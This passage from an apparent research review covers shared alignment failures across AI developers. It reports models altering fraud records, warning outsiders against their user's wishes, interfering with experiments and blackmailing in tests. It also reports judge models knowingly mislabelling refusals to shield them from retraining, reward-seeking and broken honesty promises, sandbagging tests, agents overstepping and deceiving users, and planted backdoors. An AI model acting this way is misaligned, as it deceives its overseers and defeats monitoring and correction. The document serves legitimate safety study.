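The fraud scenario gives the study's strongest evidence that models from different developers fail on the same task. Four models from four developers, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, each altered records in 85% to 100% of their runs. If separate runs are independent, all four would do so together 69% of the time (1.00 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85). A company that used one of them as a backup for another would have gained little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never altered records, so either would have been a better backup.

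Here the models obeyed their user but broke their developer's rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, tells its models to refuse to help with illicit acts. GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and declined in one run, but in others it warned the investors from the founder's own computer, which the Model Spec also forbids. The same model in the same scenario could therefore help the founder, decline, or warn the investors, and a tester who ran it once would have seen only one of these behaviours.

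Outside disclosure occurred in only 9 of 260 runs, and the differences between models are too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues were more concerned about models helping employees contact outsiders, which they could not count automatically. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 could not contact outsiders itself, so it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a message to them. They saw similar conduct in Claude Opus 4.6 and a more overt form in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These cases show that models from at least two developers can behave this way, but not how often they do.

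A model's behavior in one scenario was a poor predictor of its behavior in another. Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment in 3 runs but altered the founder's records in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered in 11 and altered no records. A single behavior score would hide these differences.

### Judges that protect their own values

The fourth scenario tested models as judges. Developers and deployers often ask one model to label another's behavior, because people cannot read millions of transcripts. Lynch and colleagues gave the judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction to help distress other AI models in an experiment or to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

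The prompt added that the developer would use transcripts with the label "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. An honest label would therefore help to remove a refusal that the judge might approve of. Each model made 90 judgements, and these are the shares it got wrong:

| Judge | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% |
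| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% |

The researchers then changed the prompt so that the wrong label, rather than the correct one, would count against the refusal. The share of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 85.6% to 16.7% for Mythos Preview. The transcripts and the question had stayed the same, so the stated use of the label must have influenced the answer. In several cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the honest answer was no, then answered yes.

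When the researchers used a stricter definition of compliance, the Claude models' rate of wrong labels fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%, and several of the models began refusing often to give a label. When the researchers instead kept the original definition and added an explicit option to decline, the Claude models mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of cases.

This failure varies by developer more clearly than any other in the study. The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers selected transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. If they had designed the search around another developer's models, they might have found values that those models would protect in the same way.

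The result matters for companies that use one Claude model to supervise another. If the first model interferes with work it objects to, the second may share the objection and approve the transcript. Models from different developers often make the same factual errors, but on this test a judge from another developer would have been much more reliable.

### How much the simulations can show

Lynch and colleagues looked for striking failures and did not try to draw a fair sample of situations. They refined the pipeline scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the fraud scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A low rate for any other model may only mean that nobody looked for a version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. Claude Opus 4.5's low rate in the fraud scenario is more convincing because they tried hard to make that model fail.

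Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 12 of its 20 pipeline runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, while no model from outside Google did so in more than two. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its stated suspicion explains little of the interference. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate on the older blackmail test rose from zero to about 7%. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Some low rates may therefore understate how often models would misbehave outside tests.

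The study also has a conflict of interest, because two of its five researchers worked for Anthropic, it was part of an Anthropic programme, and it tested Anthropic's competitors. The most alarming result in the pipeline scenario concerned a Google model. But the study also reported that Anthropic's models were by far the worst as judges, and the researchers published all their transcripts for others to check. GPT-5.5 graded the three simulations, which left less of the judgement to Anthropic but meant that GPT-5.5 also graded itself.

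### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Some of the tests checked for scheming, which here meant taking an action the model should not have taken or lying about it afterwards. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each, including an impossible programming task that the model might claim to have finished.

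On average there was "almost no difference between providers", but models from the same company differed. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did considerably worse. OpenAI also found that each model did especially well in some scenarios and especially badly in others. Two models with the same average may therefore fail in different scenarios, so one could be a useful backup for the other.

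OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios by trying to make its own smaller models fail, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. Both companies had also switched off some outside safeguards for the tests, and OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions.

Anthropic's half of the exercise also found differences among OpenAI's own models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users sought help with misuse.

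Some behaviour did differ by developer. When OpenAI tested models on factual questions without letting them look anything up, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and stated more falsehoods. This difference in how models handle gaps in their knowledge isn't misconduct, but it shows that a developer's choices can give its models a recognisable character. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a larger study from October 2025 that tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on more than 300,000 questions involving conflicts of values. Each model had its own pattern of priorities.

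### Flattery across the market

Flattery is the failure that deployers of ordinary chatbots are most likely to encounter, and researchers have measured it in many more models. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared how often 17 models abandoned a position they had taken. The rates ranged from 5.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a small model from the French developer Mistral. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had a rate of 6.7%. The rate was 17.5% or lower for all eight closed models but for only two of the nine open ones.

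This kind of failure was common, but its rate varied tenfold. Size seems to have mattered at least as much as the developer. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 gave way on 51.7% of topics, and a larger version gave way on 8.1%. Among the 12 models with a public capability score, the more capable ones gave way less often, so flattery may become rarer as models improve. The closed models all came from OpenAI and Google, so the study is weak evidence about closed models in general.

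*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models on the same 500 scenarios. In each conversation, a simulated user sent five messages and adapted them to the model's replies, because short tests can miss a model that gives in only after a long argument. The researchers scored flattery separately from sympathy, so a model did not lose marks for acknowledging that a user was upset. The models tended to yield under sustained pressure, and when the researchers told them to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive.

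The scenarios were harder than a random selection because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each place in the test and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. But every model faced the same fixed scenarios, and the researchers have released them, so anyone can count how often several models flatter the same user, which is what a deployer most needs to know.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, come closer to showing that models fail on the same inputs. They tested six small models, each from a different developer, in 38 languages. For each prompt, they supplied one reply that agreed with the user's view and one that did not, and checked which reply the model gave a higher probability. All six favoured the agreeing reply more often in five languages nearly absent from the training of AI assistants, including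 Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in widely used languages. The increase ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in other languages.

A shop's main model and its backup might therefore both perform worst with its Lao-speaking customers. The models tested were small, though, and the best closed ones may handle such languages much better. Some of the failures may also be ordinary errors, because a model with very limited Lao may have been unable to identify the better reply.

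### Does common flattery do common harm?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how chatbot sycophancy affects people's choices. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it.

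Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one they first tested. They found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

Yet participants who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the chatbot than if they used none. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push participants further apart. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot still passed on useful facts and counterarguments, and that people made allowance for its flattery. A more flattering version made choices converge less, but they still ended up no further apart than without a chatbot.

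The participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. This counts against the fear, encouraged by OpenAI's GPT-4o update, that customers will reward any amount of flattery.

These results weaken the argument that mild flattery must cause widespread harm just because most models do it. They are less relevant when a customer insists on something false and wants the chatbot to act on it, because a chatbot that agrees to an invalid refund has made a mistake whether or not it has changed the customer's mind.

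### Incidents outside designed tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the report, it also collected cases of misconduct that nobody set out to provoke. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

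The list cannot show which developer's models misbehave most, because of where the cases came from:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that the companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published safety documents | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that asked not to be named | 2 |

Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases because it described 21 in enough detail to include. A developer that published nothing would have added none. METR also selected the 18 cases from its tests, listing those it found most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and its list does not establish that all four had incidents.

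METR's evidence is useful because it excludes tests designed to provoke misconduct, and METR believes that most of the public cases happened in real use. At least two developers have therefore seen their agents overstep and mislead people during ordinary work. The cases do not show that the agents did so on the same tasks or at similar rates.

### Common failures and particular ones

Flattery seems common across the industry, as does a readiness to openly overstep instructions a model disagrees with. Helping a dishonest user hide evidence is also widespread, but the Claude models did it much less often than most others and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not do it at all. Blackmail was common in testing in 2025, but may no longer be, given Claude's later record on the same test.

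Only Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to secretly interfere with an experiment, and only Claude seems to apply false labels to protect a refusal. Both findings could change if researchers searched as hard for weak points in other models.

A second developer's model is therefore a better safeguard against some failures than others. It would probably catch a Claude judge's false label, but it might well flatter a customer whom the main model also flatters. Models from one developer also differ widely, so a deployer has to test the exact version it plans to use, using the requests that its main model handles badly.

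## Common causes of shared failures

When two separately built models flatter the same customer, the cause may be a message that would sway almost any model. Otherwise, the models probably have something in common, such as the text they learned from, similar rewards in training, a third model whose outputs they both copied, or a faulty check that both passed. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and much of it comes from small models or from experiments that study a harmless trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, in place of misconduct.

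### Overlapping pretraining data

Developers of large models all draw heavily on the public web, so a false claim repeated on many websites can enter several models at once. The 2022 experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues support this, since systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. Shared training data is a weaker explanation for shared misconduct than for shared errors. Pretraining text contains plenty of flattery and blackmail for a model to imitate, but post-training largely determines whether it does.

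The same few web pages could plant a hidden behaviour in the models of both a small developer and a much larger one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack, called poisoning, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words), and the number of poisoned documents needed to plant the behaviour stayed nearly the same across that range.

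The experiment is good evidence that adding more training data does not reduce the danger from planted documents, at least in models with up to 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Because the researchers planted the documents themselves, it does not show that such pages have reached several commercial models. Two developers may also filter the same page differently, so it could enter one model's training data but not the other's.

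Further training does not reliably remove a planted behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted one in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It worked in at most 0.2% of cases before reinforcement learning, the stage that adjusts a model according to reward signals. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it worked in 40–98% of cases on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on new ones. AI auditors that searched for it were right in only 4.5% of the cases they flagged. However, the planted behaviour happened to earn extra reward, and one that earned none might not have become more common.

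### Rewards that favour the same habit

Each developer has its own raters and users, but if most people prefer answers that agree with them, their feedback will push every model toward agreeing with users. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which believes that users' thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, though this is one company's early assessment of one update. Flattery is also common across the market, which is consistent with this explanation. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study enjoyed the more flattering chatbot less, so people do not always prefer flattery.

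The *Beam Model Technical Report* offers a way to work out when a common reward would produce a common habit. In the kind of reinforcement learning it describes, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one batch of training raises a behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it, by

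Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Training changes a behaviour's log-weight by κηπĀ, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over the group in standardised units, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. If flattery appears in 10% of attempts with an average advantage of 0.5, its log-weight rises by 0.05κη. If it appears in 1% of attempts with the same advantage, the rise is 0.005κη. A behaviour that never appears gets no increase, however well it would have scored.

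Beam's developer compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 post-training runs. A behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted the gains better than starting frequency alone. Two developers would therefore tend to produce the same habit if both models already showed some of it and both reward schemes favoured it. Overlapping data could give both models the habit, and similar raters could lead both reward schemes to favour it, so these causes may work together.

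### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn to aim for high scores from whatever grades its work, which may be another model or an automatic test. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides, according to which the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

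gap = R(grader prefers the style) − R(users prefer the style)

where R is the share of answers written in that style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they applied it to three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right one each time.

The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the researchers instead set users, leadership and the law against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run.

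In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late version of the model broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was clearly able to keep its promise, so breaking it was an alignment failure.

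Reward-seeking could become common across developers because training rewards it on so many kinds of task. The essay *Physics of RL* argues from a toy mathematical model, which is weak evidence, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, developers who broaden their training to make models more useful may all be encouraging the same failure. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread, which could help test such arguments on real models.

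Models from more than one developer show signs of this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of that model's internal activity also detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about one. But awareness of being graded is weaker evidence than a broken promise, and Højmark and colleagues' examples come only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

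Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, but the result is a reason not to assume that every developer's model has the problem.

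Developers who make different mistakes in training could also end up with models that misbehave in similar ways. OpenAI describes research in which models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly in unrelated settings. OpenAI found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread in the same way, so developers who adopt the same sound method might share its benefits.

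### Copying another model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student may train on text the teacher wrote or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Both methods pass on skills efficiently. If the teacher's answers flatter people, every student that imitates them will learn to flatter too.

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They then trained a student model on the replies that contained only numbers. After training, the student named the cat as its favourite animal more often than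 before.

Cloud and colleagues explained mathematically why a student model trained to imitate a teacher model's outputs can also acquire the teacher's other traits. If the two start from the same weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. They found no such transfer between models with different starting weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which similarities matter, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a transfer as clear when a student favoured its teacher's preferred animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students' teachers had no such preference.

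| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
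| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. Models without a shared base model can therefore pass on a trait through numbers, but the effect is usually small. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a shared base model gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A developer has these probabilities for its own models, but a rival that copies a closed model through an API usually sees only text.

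Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of training only a small set of added ones, a common method for saving money. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Some of their strongest transfers between different Pythia models required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

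Nief and colleagues found that the system prompt mattered too. One student model, trained with a system prompt that named ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same prompt. With no prompt, it mentioned them in 13.0%, close to the 8.9% for an untrained student. If a harmful trait spread this way, it might appear in one deployer's product but not another's.

Biases may be more likely to spread between developers through ordinary prose. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a set of concise answers carried a bias from one model family to another, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect the bias in the text. The same bias also seems to appear in different words depending on which model wrote the text, so a filter designed for one model's text may miss it in another's.

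Most of these experiments involve favourite animals, and none shows flattery passing from a closed commercial model to a competitor's model. Subliminal learning is probably a greater concern between models from the same developer, because a small model may be built on the same base model as a larger one and trained on the larger one's outputs. A deployer that keeps the smaller, cheaper model as a backup could then find the same trait in both.

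### Weaknesses that students inherit

A group of models may be hard to attack mainly because each has a different weakness. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation removes this protection. They counted how many different attacks it took to make every model in a group give harmful answers it should have refused to give. For a group of eight models, their measure is 1/8 if one attack works on all of them and 1 if each needs its own attack.

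Researchers trained the models on outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of attacks needed fell each time.

| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The models may have come to share their teachers' weaknesses, but further training may also have weakened each model's refusals separately. When individual models are weaker, an attack will often work on more of them, even if they have no teacher in common. In a third group, of ten small models, resistance to attack fell by 5.3% for individual models and by 15.0% on the group measure. The larger group drop hints at shared weaknesses, but the main experiments did not include the obvious comparison, a group in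 which each model learns from a different teacher.

An experiment with simple programs that recognise handwritten digits gives cleaner evidence. After 20 of them trained on one teacher's labels, it took fewer attacks to fool most of them, although each program remained about as hard to fool individually. Whether large chatbots behave the same way is still uncertain.

### Models that check other models

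Developers use models to score answers during training, filter training data and look for misconduct in finished models. If a grading model mistakes a confident falsehood for a good answer, training will reward the falsehood. Two developers that use the same grader, or graders that make the same mistake, could then train the same fault into otherwise unrelated models.

Studies support parts of this chain. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and Lynch and colleagues found that Claude judges mislabelled refusals they might approve of. Tang and colleagues found that student models acquired a preference for an animal even though a filter had removed every mention of it from the training text. But none of these studies traced a blind spot from a grader into models from two developers, so this cause rests on inference.

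Reward-seeking would make safety tests less reliable, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader may also try to satisfy the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, GPT-5.5 faced a choice between what the grader would prefer and what users would prefer. It treated the choice as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

Checking can also fail when the checkers are other agents in the same group. Tieman and Markou cite a 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused to take part. Having many agents offers little protection if they all respond to a harmful plan in the same way.

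### What similar answers reveal about origins

Tieman and Markou's study of 38 models, which used file compression to predict shared wrong answers, might seem to offer a way to trace common causes from outside. Write C(x) for the compressed size of one model's answer, C(y) for that of another model's, and C(xy) for the size of both compressed together. The distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

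If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. To correct for length and character frequency, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters in each answer, recalculated the distance, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions did not predict.

After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average correlation between this corrected distance and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The distance therefore explains only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, too little for a deployer to safely choose a backup on this basis alone.

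The association grew stronger, to −0.257, when Tieman and Markou removed each model's general tendencies and looked only at what was particular to each pair. A common origin would produce this pattern, but similar prompts or settings might too. Tieman and Markou suspect that developers' data, architectures and training methods have converged, possibly with some distillation between models, but they did not test any of these explanations.

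### Telling the causes apart

Strong models from different developers often share several of these causes, so comparing finished models rarely shows which of them produced a shared failure. The best test is an ablation, in which a developer retrains the model with one ingredient removed or replaced.

| Suspected cause | Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping data | Pretrain again without the suspect documents | The training data, and money for another run |
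| Similar rewards | Change one reward signal, or compare versions saved during training | The reward signals and the saved versions |
| A shared teacher | Train matching students on different teachers | A record of which models' outputs entered the data |
| A shared grader | Repeat the training with a different grader | The grader and its scores |

Training records can narrow down the cause before anyone runs an ablation. If a habit appears in saved versions only after reinforcement learning begins, the rewards are the leading candidate, although pretraining may have supplied the first examples. Højmark and colleagues could track o3 this way because some of them worked at OpenAI, and the Olmo test was possible because Olmo's developer had published its saved versions.

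Training records also have to be accurate. Tang and colleagues discovered that some published Pythia models labeled as having different starting weights had started from the same ones, so they retrained two models. If they had trusted the labels, they could have mistaken transfer between closely related models for transfer between unrelated ones. They could find and correct the error because Pythia is open and small enough to retrain.

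Outsiders usually have neither the records nor the saved versions of closed models, and few could afford to repeat the pretraining. They may not even know whether two models had the same teacher model. Kim and colleagues, for example, knew of no public connection that would explain why a Google model and a Writer model shared almost all their wrong answers.

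## Why closed models resist external audit

In an external audit, someone independent of the developer examines the model with enough access to check the developer's claims. Few outsiders have that much access to a closed model. A bank can send its complaints assistant a thousand test complaints, but it cannot look inside the underlying model, search the training data or learn whether other banks have reported the faults it finds.

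### What each kind of access can establish

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in their 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor sends requests and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds a few internal signals, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model.

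*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to study it separately, because a developer may be generous with one but not the others. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, but much of its argument also applies to alignment failures.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
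|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That a failure exists, and often that the model could have avoided it | Rare failures, and the cause |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to a reply it did not give | Why it came close |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote down a motive or noticed the test | Motives it did not write down |
| Weights and internal activity | Which internal activity the behaviour depends on | Which part of training produced it |
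| Training data and company records | Where the behaviour probably came from, and whether the developer knew | Whatever nobody recorded |

Outputs alone are enough for some audits, such as checking whether a shop's chatbot changes its refund rule when a customer insists. Rare failures are harder to find. If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

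(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in one conversation per thousand, 1,000 test conversations have a 37% chance of missing the failure, and an auditor needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a product with a million conversations a day, it would happen about 1,000 times daily.

Token probabilities can save much of this work. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the chatbot has a 0.1% chance of opening its answer with "Yes", an auditor can read that figure from a single request. But the auditor has to know which reply to look for, and the method is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, because their answers depend on reasoning that changes from run to run.

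Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide or summarise this text for customers. Charnock and colleagues note that the raw reasoning can help an auditor tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. The same distinction separates an alignment failure from an ordinary error.

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can change that activity as well as observe it, as researchers did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Nobody could have run that experiment through an ordinary API.

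Company records contain information that auditors cannot get by examining the model. For example, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release. An outsider with a perfect copy of the weights would not have learned this. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, the company provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

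A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that access to a model's weights and training data can determine whether auditors find a flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting quirks in the systems that score answers during training, such as a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. Because only one team lacked that access, its failure may have been bad luck. The training data also included documents describing the quirks, which gave the other teams clues that an accidental flaw might not leave.

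Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get black-box access, little technical information, and days instead of weeks to do their work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access for large jumps in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Under that scheme, evaluators would probably have had only black-box access to the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because the update was supposed to be minor.

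### Which model is the auditor testing?

An auditor's findings are useful to a deployer only if they concern the model that the deployer uses. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders can confirm this for nine developers. Their scorecard has 29 questions about matters such as version names, release notes and safety evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall answered them using public documents and ordinary API access. On average, developers scored 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8.

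The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer does publicly | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders trace an API reply to the evaluation of the model behind it | 0 |
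| Ties its content policy to particular versions | 0 |

Most of these developers publish serious safety work, but outsiders cannot confirm that it describes the model they are using. For example, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match those names to the dated snapshots offered in the API.

Anthropic came closest, reporting that it had evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions.

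One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence but did not rescore everything. A developer's exact total is therefore less reliable than the zeros, for which both researchers specifically sought counterexamples. The scores measure disclosure, so a developer with a low score may still keep excellent private records.

Shared failures are hard to confirm without a link between evaluations and products. If two banks notice that their assistants have become too agreeable, they cannot confirm that both run the same system, and neither bank can tell whether a published flattery score applies to its own assistant.

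### Terms that discourage testing

Six of the nine developers have terms of service that may deter independent tests. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, forbids customers to use its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their models to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these restrictions could also cover benchmarking. Cohere also had the highest percentage on the scorecard after Abraham and Bucknall adjusted for questions that did not apply to it, so a developer can disclose a lot about its models while forbidding customers to check what it discloses.

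Developers have enforced such terms at least once. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Because OpenAI is a direct rival, the case is a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat a university. But a researcher who depends on API access for other work may not want to risk losing it, and would have little recourse if the developer closed the account.

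### Models that recognise the test

Even an auditor with permission to test the right model may measure only how it behaves when it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question correctly.

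Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples with this threat, and in none of the comparison samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. The good scores may therefore mean that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag, or that it recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. An auditor who saw only the answers would have had no reason to consider the second possibility. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5, but an ordinary customer's auditor does not get them.

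### Time, staff and money

Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer evaluations let auditors design tests for the particular model and repeat those that go wrong. At the long end of their range, an evaluation lasts more than 20 working days, which takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a launch.

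Money also limits what an auditor's tests can reveal. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI accepts that such a score shows what a model can do on a particular budget, not the most it can do. An auditor with a tenth of a developer's budget could therefore judge the same model less dangerous than the developer would.

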